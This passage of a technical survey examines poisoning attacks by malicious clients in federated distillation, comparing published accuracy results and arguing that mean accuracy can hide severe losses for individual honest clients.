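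The loss-maximisation attack isn't necessarily the best attack on accuracy. In the example with an honest average of (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), a client using it would predict "ship" and fail to flip the label, but predicting "dog" would flip it. Roux and colleagues don't test an attack that always predicts the second most likely class.

In the class-prior attack, the attackers take the honest clients' top class and predict the class least similar to it. They might, for example, label every cat a ship. Two classes count as similar if a reference model tends to give both above-average probability on the same examples. The experiments use the pretrained model mentioned earlier as the reference, but Roux and colleagues suggest that attackers could instead use the server's model from a previous round.

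With nine attackers among twenty clients and plain averaging, Roux and colleagues measured these final accuracies:

| Attack | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (all twenty clients honest) | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Random label flipping | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Loss-maximisation | 54.6% | 73.4% |
| Class-prior | 45.9% | 68.4% |

Each figure is the test accuracy of the single model on the server, averaged over two runs, and all clients' private data come from the same distribution. The figures therefore don't measure differences between clients.

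Part of the drop from the first row may be due to missing data. Comparisons among the three attacks are cleaner because each leaves the same number of honest clients with the same amount of data. On CINIC-10, the class-prior attack lowered accuracy by 31.0 points more than random label flipping did. This difference comes from the choice of false labels rather than the number of attackers.

The loss-maximisation attack also worked on harder tasks, lowering accuracy from 66.8% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.0% to 40.3% on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs in 14 classes. But its results can vary a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation over two runs was 8.6 points, so they differed by at least 12 points. The five-point gap between the loss-maximisation and class-prior attacks on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger. The ranking is clearer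 on CINIC-10, where the standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.4 points.

### Why random labels do so little

Random label flipping lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 by only 3.3 points. This is surprising because, at α = 0.45, the attack changes the top class of almost every shared label whose margin is below the threshold of 0.82, except where the random class is the correct one.

A likely explanation is that a network learns what similar images have in common. Suppose the honest clients' predictions for each of a thousand cat photographs average 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". Under random label flipping with ten classes, the attackers assign each class to about a hundred of the photographs. Averaged over all thousand, they contribute 0.045 to every class. The overall average is then 0.43 for "cat" and 0.18 for "dog", so a model that learns it still predicts "cat". In general, random flipping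 multiplies the average margin by (1 − α) but never reverses it.

The class-prior attack adds its whole 0.45 to the same class for every cat that the honest clients recognise. The other photographs don't correct this error, so the network can learn to label cats as ships. The loss-maximisation attack probably lies between the two. The class to which honest clients give the lowest probability may vary between cat photographs, because it depends on small differences between probabilities near zero, but it is never a plausible class.

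This explanation fits Roux and colleagues' ranking of the attacks on CINIC-10, but they don't test it. On CIFAR-10, they find that the class-prior attack does more damage than the loss-maximisation attack in the early rounds, but final accuracy is similar under both. Early in training, the honest clients' lowest probabilities may be mostly noise, which would make the loss-maximisation attack behave more like random flipping.

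If the explanation is right, consistency matters as much as the number of flipped labels. An attacker who wants the model to fail on one class needs to predict the same wrong class for most examples of it, and has to meet the threshold only for typical examples.

### An earlier attack and the question of whose accuracy fell

Before these experiments, Tang and colleagues had proposed the Federated Distillation Logits Attack (FDLA). A malicious client ranks the classes by its own model's confidence, gives the top class the lowest confidence, and gives every other class the confidence of the class ranked just above it. A prediction of (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) for cat, dog and ship becomes (0.01, 0.72, 0.27). The attack therefore promotes the second-ranked class, which is the easiest class to promote according to the flip threshold.

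Tang and colleagues tested FDLA with 50 clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed on house numbers. The clients predict on their private examples, so the results don't transfer directly to systems with a public dataset. In the basic form of federated distillation, average accuracy on SVHN fell from 78.7% without an attack to 58.2% with 30% attackers. When the attackers sent random values or zeros instead, the damage was about the same, with accuracy falling to 59.9% and 55.4%, respectively.

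It is doubtful that honest clients suffered these losses. According to a follow-up by the same group, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, the original measure averages over all clients' models, including the attackers' own. The follow-up also explains that an FDLA attacker trains on its own false answers, which ruins its model. Suppose that this was the only damage: the attackers' models fell to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, and the honest clients lost nothing. The averages would then be very close to the published ones:

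| Attackers | SVHN, reported | SVHN, if only attackers lost accuracy | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, if only attackers lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 65.3% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |

A drop of 20 points in this measure could occur without harm to any honest client. The match doesn't prove that this happened, because other combinations of losses give the same averages.

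The follow-up reports the honest clients' average accuracy separately. With FDLA on SVHN, it was 65.7%, 67.7% and 68.5% at attacker shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, against 66.5% for all clients without an attack. The honest clients seem to have lost almost no accuracy. The slight rise may not be a benefit of the attack, because the 66.5% includes the clients that later become attackers, and these may have had below-average accuracy.

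However, the two papers' results are not fully consistent. In the follow-up, even the average over all clients stays between 65.2% and 66.4% under FDLA, so the attackers' models can't have fallen to chance there. Accuracy without an attack is also 12 points lower than in the original paper, although the papers describe nearly the same setup. The follow-up explains neither difference, so FDLA's original figures are poor evidence of harm to honest clients.

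The follow-up's own attack is clearly harmful. It gives the runner-up a fixed positive value S and every other class −S, while the attacker keeps training its own model on correct information. Honest clients' average accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.5% | 58.8% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 53.1% | 45.2% | 41.2% |
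| CINIC-10 | 53.2% | 48.3% | 45.5% | 32.1% |

On SVHN, attackers did more damage when they made up 20% of clients than when they made up 30%. This suggests that results vary considerably between runs, but the paper gives no standard deviations. Honest clients still lost accuracy in all nine cases.

These numbers probably overstate what the same attackers could do in a system that accepts only soft labels. The attack uses negative values, which can't be probabilities, and attackers can increase their influence by choosing a larger S. In the follow-up's tests on SVHN, accuracy fell further as S grew. With soft labels, the strongest attack would put probability 1 on the runner-up, and the threshold α/(1 − α) would apply. If 30% of clients were attackers, they could flip a label only where the honest margin was below 0.43.

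## Which honest clients are harmed, and compared with what

An attack harms an honest client if the client's model ends up less accurate than it would otherwise have been. To measure how much accuracy the attack removed, we can compare the model with the one the client would have got from the same collaboration without attackers. We can also compare it with a model the client trains alone, to see whether the client should have joined at all.

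The two comparisons can disagree, as three invented clients show:

| Client | Training alone | Collaboration without attackers | Collaboration under attack | Effect of the attack | Difference from training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 78% | −7 | +8 |
| B | 80% | 74% | 74% | 0 | −6 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 76% | −9 | −4 |

Client A loses seven points to the attack but still does better than it would alone. Client B loses nothing to the attack, but it should have trained alone because collaborating with honest clients lowers its accuracy by six points. Client C would have gained from an honest collaboration, but the attack lowers its accuracy by more than that gain. For every client, the difference from training alone is the effect of honest collaboration plus the effect of the attack. Separating the two requires the client's accuracy when it trains alone, in an honest collaboration,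 and under attack.

The client's private data, test data, architecture and amount of training should be the same in all three runs. Leaving the Byzantine clients out of the run without an attack, instead of making them honest as Roux and colleagues do, would isolate the effect of the false predictions.

Experiments with attackers often omit the baseline in which each client trains alone. Roux and colleagues don't report it, nor do Tang and colleagues in their study of the peak-controlled attack. Kovalchuk and colleagues report it, but their experiment has no attackers. They gave each of twenty clients 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from every class. Clients' average accuracy was 42.4% when they trained alone and 58.0% after one round of distillation. An attack on that round would have had to lower average accuracy by more than 15.6 points to make training alone better for the average client.

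### A class that few clients know

The same attack can leave most classes untouched and ruin one. Suppose that eight honest and two Byzantine hospitals use plain averaging to label scans. R is a rare disease, and S and T are common diseases that resemble it. Seven of the honest hospitals have seen few cases of R and are unsure about it, while the eighth is a specialist and recognises it with certainty. The two Byzantine hospitals vote for S. On a typical scan of R, the predictions are:

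| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven non-specialists | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The specialist | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the eight honest hospitals | 0.475 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Each of the two Byzantine hospitals | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shared label | 0.38 | 0.445 | 0.175 |

The honest margin of R over S is 0.17, below the flip threshold of 2/8 = 0.25, so the shared label now favors S. On a scan of a common disease, all eight honest hospitals might assign 0.80 to the right answer and 0.12 to its closest rival. That margin is 0.68, so the right answer still leads by 0.64 to 0.296 after two false votes. If margins on the other common diseases are at least as large, the attack flips labels only for R.

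Most of the margin on R comes from the specialist, since the other seven clients score R only 0.05 above S. If one of those seven were also a specialist, the margin would be 0.29 and the label would stay R despite the attack. The label would also stay R if the attackers voted for T, though only by 0.38 to 0.375. The attack works because the attackers vote for S, the disease that the non-specialists already confuse with R.

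Kovalchuk and colleagues analyse this weakness of averaging for honest clients. They study class mismatch, in which each client has data from only some classes while the public dataset contains all of them. They compare the shared labels with those of a reference model, the one that minimises the average loss over all clients, and prove that

mean squared error of the shared labels ≤ B² + σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · χ)

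B measures the systematic error that remains in the combined prediction. σ² is an upper bound on the random variation in each client's predictions, and ρ is an upper bound on how strongly these variations are correlated between clients. χ measures how far the server concentrates its weights on a few clients. Under plain averaging with M clients, χ is 1/M, its smallest possible value.

With twenty clients, plain averaging cuts the uncorrelated part of the random error to a twentieth, but it doesn't do the same for systematic error. A client whose training data contains no ships, for example, tends to mistake ships for the same few classes.

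The analysis doesn't cover attackers, but its terms offer a way to think about them. A Byzantine client that always sends the same false label for an image has no random variation, so its whole error is systematic. That error can add to the honest clients' systematic error, as the votes for S do, or partly cancel it. But the bound is an average over the public dataset, so it can't show which classes are affected or which clients are harmed.

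### What happens to the specialist

In the client-model scheme, the specialist also has correctly labelled scans of R, which can counteract the false shared labels. Suppose it trains on private and public scans together with equal weight, and its model can't distinguish the two kinds. If there are n public scans of R with the shared label above for each private scan labelled R, the total target is 1 + 0.38n for R and 0.445n for S. The total for R is larger as long as there is at least one private scan for about every 15 public ones.

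The seven other hospitals have few such scans. The attack makes them train on labels that favor S, when an honest collaboration would have given them labels that favored R by 0.17, a clearer signal than their own. Their accuracy on R is lower than in an honest collaboration, and probably lower than if they had trained alone, since alone they leaned slightly towards R. But if R accounts for 1% of their patients, the attack lowers each hospital's accuracy on its own patients by at most one percentage point.

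The server-model scheme reverses this. The specialist's private data can influence the central model only through one vote in ten. In the protocol of Roux and colleagues, the specialist relearns R from its own scans in every round, votes for it and is outvoted. Training ends with the server's model. If 40% of the specialist's patients have R and the final model diagnoses all of them with S, the specialist's accuracy on its own patients is up to 40 percentage points lower than if it had trained alone. The specialist could repair the model by training it further on private data, but the protocol doesn't include this step.

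The way the schemes work therefore suggests that the specialist is relatively safe in one and harmed most in the other. None of the experiments with attackers described so far measured what happens to a client with rare data under either scheme.

Experiments without attackers show that private data don't always protect clients as much as this calculation suggests. Yang and Tae (2023), in *Federated Distillation Methodology for Label-based Group Structures*, divided clients into groups that each held only some of the ten digits in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten numbers. Every client trained for 25 passes on its private digits, then for 40 passes on the public images with shared labels, and did no private training after that. When the groups differed in size and all received the same shared labels, accuracy in the small groups tended to fall sharply, sometimes almost to zero.

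The larger groups had presumably outvoted the small ones on digits that the larger groups had never seen. Each client in a small group had trained on correct labels for its own digits, but it then trained on the shared labels. Private data are therefore more likely to correct false shared labels if the client trains on the private data at the same time or afterwards. Even then, the correction may be incomplete if bad early labels do lasting damage, as Roux and colleagues suspected in their server's model.

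### Harm without attackers

The losses in those small groups would look like the work of an attacker if we compared them only with the results of training alone. Kovalchuk and colleagues measured how much accuracy plain averaging loses to class mismatch when every client is honest. They trained twenty clients on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of classes each client had. They also tested an alternative to plain averaging that gave a client more weight on images for which its logits resembled those it produced on its own data.

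| Classes per client | Plain averaging | Weighted averaging | Most a client could score by knowing only its own classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7% | 39.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 59.4% | 30% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50% |
| 9 | 75.4% | 73.2% | 90% |

The accuracies are averages over clients and three runs, each taken at its best round and tested on all ten classes. The last column is calculated from the number of classes each client has. A client trained alone on two of ten equally common classes can classify at most 20% of the test images correctly. With two classes per client, plain averaging therefore improved little on what clients could have achieved alone. The shared predictions still contained useful information, since weighting them differently nearly doubled the accuracy. As they stand, these weights don't defend against attackers, because each client supplies the statistical model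 that the server uses to judge that client.

*Whom to Trust?* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2025) gives a different impression with a very similar division of CIFAR-10, in which fifteen clients also had two classes each. The clients averaged 88.0% alone and 73.9% with FedCT, a method in which clients share only their top class for each public example and train on the majority vote. A client trained alone on two classes can't reach 88% on a test of all ten, so these figures must refer to the clients' own classes. Collaboration lowered average accuracy by 14 points on that test, whereas a test on all ten classes would have limited clients training alone to 20%.

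Whether a client loses by joining therefore depends on what it needs its model for. A hospital that will only see the diseases it already treats should measure accuracy on those. One that expects new kinds of patients should test on a wider range of cases, where even mediocre shared labels may help.

When accuracy is measured also matters. Kovalchuk and colleagues found that accuracy on clients' own classes improved over the rounds compared with training without communication, which seems to contradict the FedCT result. But they measured it right after each client had trained on its private data, when any damage from the shared labels would be smallest. The two methods also combine predictions differently, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

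Abourayya and colleagues also report results for individual clients on Office-10, a dataset of pictures of ten kinds of object from four sources. Each client held the pictures from one source. All four clients had the same classes, but their pictures looked different.

| Client | Training alone | FedCT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 38.7% | 57.2% | +18.5 |
| Amazon | 71.4% | 74.0% | +2.6 |
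| Webcam | 76.3% | 70.3% | −6.0 |
| DSLR camera | 81.3% | 68.7% | −12.5 |
| Average | 66.9% | 67.6% | +0.7 |

The weakest client gained the most accuracy and the strongest lost the most, while the average barely changed. All the harm came from honest clients. If researchers had included an attacker and compared the results only with each client training alone, they would have blamed the attacker for DSLR's 12.5-point loss. On DomainNet, a similar dataset with six styles of image, five of the six clients lost accuracy with FedCT, and the client with quick line drawings lost 17.6 points.

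A client can limit such losses by paying less attention to shared labels that don't suit it. In FedMosaic, the method that Abourayya and colleagues propose, each client multiplies the loss on the shared labels by

λ = exp(−(shared-label loss − private loss) / private loss)

If both losses are 0.5, λ is 1. If the shared-label loss rises to 2.0, λ falls to 0.05 and the client trains almost alone. FedMosaic also gives more weight in the vote to clients that report more confidence. With both changes, no client on Office-10 did worse than when it trained alone, and the DSLR client did equally well either way.

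This should also help against an attacker who falsifies labels for the whole public dataset, but Abourayya and colleagues argue only informally that FedMosaic resists Byzantine clients. λ would hardly react to an attack on one rare class, because it depends on the average loss over all public examples. Suppose both losses start at 0.5 and the attack raises the loss to 3.0 on the 1% of examples that belong to R. The average rises by only 0.025, and λ falls from 1 to 0.95.

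### What the peak-controlled attack did to each group

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring who suffers from an attack, because they report separate averages for honest clients. They tested their peak-controlled attack, which promotes the runner-up class, on basic federated distillation and on FedCache, where the server stores clients' predictions on their own samples and draws on them later. When 30% of FedCache clients were attackers, the honest clients averaged 26.9% accuracy on SVHN and 24.9% on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, all clients averaged 44.3% and 53.0%, respectively.

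Those baselines again include the future attackers. For several variations of the SVHN experiment, however, the paper lists a separate average without an attack for the honest clients. The attackers' own accuracy then follows by arithmetic, because the overall average combines the two groups in known proportions. The table shows the results for FedCache with 20% attackers, and the figures for attackers are calculated in this way:

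| Variation | Honest clients, no attack → attack | Loss | Attackers, no attack → attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients | 65.6% → 57.2% | 8.4 | 83.0% → 48.4% | 34.6 |
| 200 clients | 33.1% → 20.5% | 12.6 | 34.0% → 17.9% | 16.1 |
| Dirichlet concentration 0.5 | 56.6% → 38.5% | 18.1 | 52.9% → 34.6% | 18.3 |
| Dirichlet concentration 3.0 | 37.3% → 22.6% | 14.7 | 37.7% → 22.7% | 14.9 |
| Three different architectures | 55.5% → 35.6% | 20.0 | 47.0% → 25.9% | 21.1 |

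The attackers lost at least as much as the honest clients in every row, although Tang and colleagues designed the attack to spare the attackers' own models. The attackers also train on the labels the server returns, so they learn the errors they helped introduce.

With ten clients, two of them attackers, the measured loss depends considerably on the baseline. Average accuracy across all ten fell by 13.6 points, mostly because the attackers' two models had been the best and deteriorated badly. Comparing the eight honest clients under attack with all ten clients beforehand gives a loss of 11.8 points, while comparing them with the same eight beforehand gives 8.4. Even the 8.4-point loss is uncertain, because the honest clients' average rose by 2.5 to 3.9 points under three weaker attacks, which may reflect variation between runs.

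The paper's experiment also doesn't settle whether heterogeneity makes honest clients more vulnerable. Tang and colleagues seem to treat a Dirichlet concentration of 3.0 as the most heterogeneous setting, although a higher concentration means more even data. If the concentration is read the usual way, honest clients lost more accuracy when data were more skewed, 18.1 points against 14.7. But they started from a higher accuracy, so they lost a smaller fraction of it, 32% against 39%.

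Some evidence suggests that differences between clients' data can make attacks more damaging. Reguieg and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, accuracy under plain averaging collapsed once attackers exceeded 10% to 20% of clients. Roux and colleagues, whose clients had data similar to one another's, still reached 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their most damaging attack, with 45% of clients malicious. This difference would be expected if skewed data leave smaller margins, but the experiments also use different methods, so heterogeneity may not be the only cause.

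Neither of these comparisons shows how the harm is distributed among honest clients, and Tang and colleagues don't report individual accuracies either. In one of their tests, the number of times the models mistook cats for deer rose under attack from 5,014 to 10,620 out of 50,000 predictions, which matches 50 models each classifying the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. Spread evenly, the 5,606 extra errors would come to about 112 per model. But a model that mistook about 100 cats for deer before the attack could mistake up to 900 more, so seven models could account for the entire increase.

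## What mean accuracy and worst-client accuracy each show

An average over clients can't show which models did badly, and neither can the total count of cats mistaken for deer. To see which clients an attack harms, we need each honest client's accuracy, or at least a summary that is sensitive to a few clients doing badly.

Let K be the number of honest clients and Aᵢ the accuracy of client i, meaning the share of its test examples that its model classifies correctly. Researchers summarise these K numbers in five ways:

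| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Ā = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_K) / K |
| Worst-client accuracy | A_min = the smallest of A₁, …, A_K |
| Gap | Ā − A_min |
| Worst-tenth accuracy | average of the K/10 smallest accuracies, with K/10 rounded up |
| Spread (standard deviation) | s = √[((A₁ − Ā)² + … + (A_K − Ā)²) / K] |

All five statistics must exclude Byzantine clients. This matters most for the minimum, because a single attacker with a ruined model would determine the worst-client accuracy but would have only a one-twentieth weight in an average over twenty clients.

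Three invented federations of twenty honest clients show how much the measures can disagree:

| Clients' accuracies | Mean | Spread | Worst client | Gap | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90%, ten at 70% | 80% | 10 | 70% | 10 | 70% |
| Eighteen at 83.3%, two at 50% | 80% | 10 | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| Nineteen at 82.3%, one at 36.4% | 80% | 10 | 36.4% | 43.6 | 59.4% |

The federations all have the same mean and spread, but the worst client's accuracy ranges from 36.4% to 70%. For a given spread s, the gap between the mean and the worst client can be anything from s/√(K − 1) to s·√(K − 1), which is 2.3 to 43.6 points for these numbers. The third federation has the lowest accuracy of the second and third when measured by the worst client, but the second is lower when measured by the worst tenth. The two measures can disagree because the worst tenth of twenty clients is an average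 of two. With ten clients or fewer, the worst tenth is the worst client, and with a thousand it is an average of a hundred.

None of the five measures gives the largest drop in any one client's accuracy. To find it, we have to compare each client's accuracy in two runs, because the worst client in one run may not be the client whose accuracy fell the most. On Office-10, for example, FedCT raised worst-client accuracy by 18.5 points and shrank the gap from 28 points to 10, but the DSLR client's accuracy fell by 12.5 points.

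### What the test set contains

Each Aᵢ also depends on the test data. If aᵢc is the accuracy of client i's model on class c, and wᵢc is the share of class c in the test, then

Aᵢ = Σ wᵢc · aᵢc, summed over the classes.

A common test set has the same share of each class for every client. Each client can instead be tested on its own mix of classes, or on only the classes it holds, in the same proportions to one another as in the common test set.

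Suppose the common test set has ten classes in equal numbers, and a client's data is 90% cats and 10% dogs. The client's model recognises 95% of cats, 40% of dogs and 50% of every other class. Its accuracy is 53.5% on the common test set, 89.5% on the client's own mix, and 67.5% on cats and dogs in equal numbers. All three figures are correct, yet this client might rank last in its federation on the common test set and first when each client is tested on its own mix.

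The choice also determines which attacks affect the score. If an attacker lowers the client's accuracy on ships from 50% to 0%, the common-test score falls by 5 points, but the other two scores don't change because the client's data contains no ships.

### One model for all clients

In the server-model scheme, all clients get the same score on a common test set. Worst-client accuracy therefore equals mean accuracy, and the gap and the spread are zero, so reporting these alongside the mean adds no information.

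If we instead test the shared model on each client's own mix of classes, no client's score can fall below the model's accuracy on its weakest class, provided that examples of each class look alike across clients. A client that holds only the weakest class scores exactly that accuracy. A table of accuracies by class would therefore give a floor for every possible client, which the single accuracy on the common test set does not. When the clients' mixes average out to the mix of the common test set, that single accuracy equals the clients' mean accuracy on their own mixes, so it hides drops in accuracy for individual clients.

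The class-prior attack of Roux and colleagues left their server's model with 45.9% accuracy on CINIC-10. The model could have scored 45.9% on each of the ten classes, or 91.8% on five classes and 0% on the other five. In the second case, the model would be useless to a client that needed only the classes with 0% accuracy. No client in their experiment had such narrow needs, because all clients had similar data.

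### How much a mean can hide

If one of K clients loses d points of accuracy and the others stay the same, mean accuracy falls by d/K. For example, if one of 20 clients drops from 85% to 35%, its model is wrong about two times in three, but the mean falls by only 2.5 points. With 100 clients, the mean would fall by 0.5 points, and with 1,000, by 0.05 points.

Changes of this size are easy to mistake for chance. Roux and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeated runs on CIFAR-10 when all clients were honest. If a mean over twenty clients varied as much, one client's accuracy would have to fall by 24 points to move the mean by one standard deviation.

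When the mean accuracy over K clients falls by δ, one client may have lost as much as K·δ if no other client gained, and more if others did. Its loss cannot exceed the accuracy it started with.

Cronus shows what this means for published results. Chang and colleagues conclude that none of their attacks did it much harm, because accuracy under the strongest attack stayed within about two points of accuracy without one. The last column below is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that the averages cover honest clients only:

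| Dataset | Honest clients | No attack | Strongest attack | Fall in the mean | Most that one client could have lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 1.3 | 41.6 |
| MNIST | 28 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 1.5 | 42.0 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 16 | 89.6% | 88.0% | 1.6 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 80.1% | 78.0% | 2.1 | 33.6 |

These figures are limits. The averages can't rule out that one client in each experiment lost a quarter of its accuracy or more, but the losses may also have been spread evenly, at about two points each. In one passage, Chang and colleagues also give a fall of 4.8 points for CIFAR-10, which doesn't match their table and would allow a single client to lose 76.8 points.

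Mean accuracy can be high even when one client's accuracy is low. For K clients with mean accuracy Ā, the worst client's accuracy is lowest when all the others are at 100%, which leaves it at K·Ā − (K − 1)·100%. With twenty clients, this minimum is above zero only when the mean is above 95%. At a mean of 97%, the worst client could still be at 40%.

### The worst client, the worst attack and the worst run

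Papers on Byzantine clients often use "worst", but usually to describe attacks. Experimenters try several attacks on the same system and report the accuracy under the most damaging one. For example, Chang and colleagues report a "Worst accuracy" of 78.0% for Cronus on CIFAR-10. The worst client's accuracy under that attack may have been far lower. Roux and colleagues similarly argue that the best defence is the one that loses the least accuracy against its most effective attack.

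*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from parameter sharing. Twenty clients, five of them Byzantine, train one model to read handwritten digits by sending the server gradients. The researchers test each combination rule against six attacks and list the lowest of the six accuracies in a column headed "Worst Case". An existing rule based on the Huber loss, which limits the pull of distant values, reached between 95.9% and 97.2% under four of the attacks but 9.8% under another, so its "Worst Case" entry is 9.8%. The column is useful for someone who doesn't know which attack to expect, but it doesn't measure differences between clients, because there is only one model.

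The same rule's results also show why the worst run matters. Under the sixth attack, the rule's accuracy averaged 32.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points. Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so a deviation that large around that mean is possible only if some runs collapsed and others went well. A user gets only one run, and probably none of the runs had an accuracy near 32%.

An experiment with several clients, attacks and runs has a minimum over each of the three, and a report has to say which one it gives. The order of averaging and taking minima also affects the result. Suppose client A scores 40% in the first run and 80% in the second, and client B does the reverse. If we average each client's scores over the runs first, both clients have 60%, so the worst-client accuracy is 60%. If we take the lowest score in each run first, we get 40% both times, so the average is 40%. The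 second order measures how well the worst client in a run does on average, whichever client that is. It is also the only sensible order when each run divides the data afresh, because "client 7" then has different data in each run.

### A mean of 80.8% with one client at 30.7%

The clearest measurement of mean accuracy hiding a failed client comes from an experiment without attackers. In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) trained ten clients to sort AG News articles into four topics, sharing parameters through FedAvg. A Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 made the clients' data very uneven, with one client holding 34,742 of the 120,000 training articles and another holding 118. The clients adjusted less than 1% of the parameters of DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

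After 50 rounds, mean accuracy was 80.8% and the worst client's accuracy was 30.7%. The other nine clients must have averaged 86.4%, so one client's failure lowered the mean by less than six points. The gap was wider at round 5, when the mean had already passed 75% but the worst client was at 2%. Someone tracking only the mean at that point would have thought the system was learning quickly.

The worst client's accuracy also kept moving after the mean had nearly settled:

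| Round | Mean accuracy | Worst-client accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78.3% | 20.5% | 57.8 |
| 50 | 80.8% | 30.7% | 50.1 |

Worst-client accuracy fluctuated between 15% and 32% from round 15 to round 50. The final figure is close to the top of that range, so stopping at another round could have halved it. Because the result from a single round can depend on luck, a curve over rounds is more informative.

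Weighting the mean by the amount of data each client has, as some researchers do, would have made the failure even harder to see. Naseer and Shoaib identify the worst client as the one with 118 articles, and a 50-point loss there would lower a data-weighted mean by only 0.05 points.

Naseer and Shoaib score each client on the part of the common test set that belongs to the client's own classes, and they describe the worst client's data as coming from one class. If they tested the shared model, the 30.7% is its accuracy on that class alone. The low figure depends on this choice of test, because the shared model would have given all ten clients the same score on the full common test set.

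The second dataset, Sentiment140, shows the effect of the test set even more plainly. The task is to classify tweets as positive or negative. A smaller network, TextCNN, had a mean accuracy of 63.2%, but its worst client scored 0.0%. A model can get every answer wrong on a two-class task if the client's test tweets all belong to one class and the model always predicts the other. If the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

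The same choice of test casts doubt on one of the good results. When the data was divided more evenly, at Dirichlet concentrations of 1.0 and 5.0, the gap for DistilBERT on AG News was exactly zero, which Naseer and Shoaib call effectively perfect fairness. But at those settings almost certainly every client had some articles from all four topics, so each client's test was the full common test set, on which a shared model necessarily scores the same for everyone. TextCNN showed gaps of 5.6 and 3.1 points on the same division of the data, which a single shared model tested in this way could not have produced. Naseer and Shoaib may have scored the two models differently, for example by testing TextCNN after each client had trained it further.

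The TextCNN results at a concentration of 0.1 also contain an error. The main table and a figure caption give the worst client's accuracy as 54.5%, and the table gives a gap of 32.2 points, but the text twice gives the worst client's final accuracy as about 32%. The table's two numbers add up to the mean of 86.6%, apart from rounding, so arithmetic can't show which is the accuracy and which is the gap. If the text is right, the gap for TextCNN was about 54 points, more than DistilBERT's 50.1, which would reverse the paper's main claim that the worst client fares worse under the larger model.

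The DistilBERT figures are consistent with one another and don't depend on this error, but they come from one random seed and one division of the data. Another division might have had no client with 118 articles. The experiment proves that worst-client accuracy can be far below a respectable mean, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also can't show how attackers affect clients in federated distillation, because it involved no attackers and no shared predictions. Since worst-client accuracy can be very low without an attack, a low value is evidence of an attack only if we know what the value was without one.

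### The lowest tenth of a thousand clients

When there are many clients, the worst one's accuracy shows little about how common failure is. In *CRAFT*, Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026) use worst-tenth accuracy instead. They too study parameter sharing without attackers. Their method replaces the average of the clients' updates with an update chosen not to conflict with any participating client's own. They tested it with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, alongside FedAvg and many variants, including FedAvgM and FedAdaGrad, which change how the server applies the averaged update.

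| Method | Mean | Worst tenth | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.6% | 1.5% | 19.5 |
| FedAdaGrad | 42.7% | 7.2% | 20.6 |
| FedAvgM | 46.3% | 4.0% | 24.1 |
| CRAFT | 80.6% | 47.9% | 15.9 |

Under FedAvg, a hundred clients averaged 1.5% accuracy, far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. All clients had the same model, so their accuracies must differ because their test data differ. CRAFT is best on every measure, so choosing by the mean alone would give the same result. The choice between the two FedAvg variants is less obvious, because FedAvgM has the higher mean by 3.6 points but FedAdaGrad does better for the worst tenth of clients.

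A small spread can also be misleading. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg left most clients with accuracy near zero, so the spread was small and the system looked fair. Wang and colleagues therefore compare spreads only between methods with similar means. The gap needs the same caution when there are attackers, because an attack that reduced every client to guessing would bring the gap to zero.

### Whose accuracy appears in experiments with attackers

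In the main experiments on attacks against federated distillation, nearly all the published figures are means or the scores of one central model:

| Work | Accuracy reported under attack | Differences between honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Roux and colleagues | One server model on a common test set, averaged over runs | None possible on this test |
| Chang and colleagues | Clients' final models, summarised in one figure for the strongest attack | Not in the main results |
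| Tang and colleagues, first attack (FDLA) | Average over all clients' models, including the attackers' | Not in the main results |
| The same group's peak-controlled attack | Separate averages for all clients and for honest clients | Not reported |
| Reguieg and colleagues | One final accuracy for each way of combining predictions | Worst client and spread, but only in a test that mentions no attackers |

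Except for the two attacks by Tang's group, these experiments use a public dataset, but their figures under attack don't show results for individual honest clients. That is natural in the server-model scheme, where the goal is to train a central model, but it leaves out more in the client-model scheme, where each client relies on its own model.

A limited search found no experiment that measured worst-client accuracy under attack in federated distillation with a public dataset. One may exist, but the results above can't substitute for it. Chang and colleagues probably came closest, since they must have had each client's accuracy to calculate the averages they reported for runs without an attack.

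## Robust aggregation and its effect on unusual honest clients

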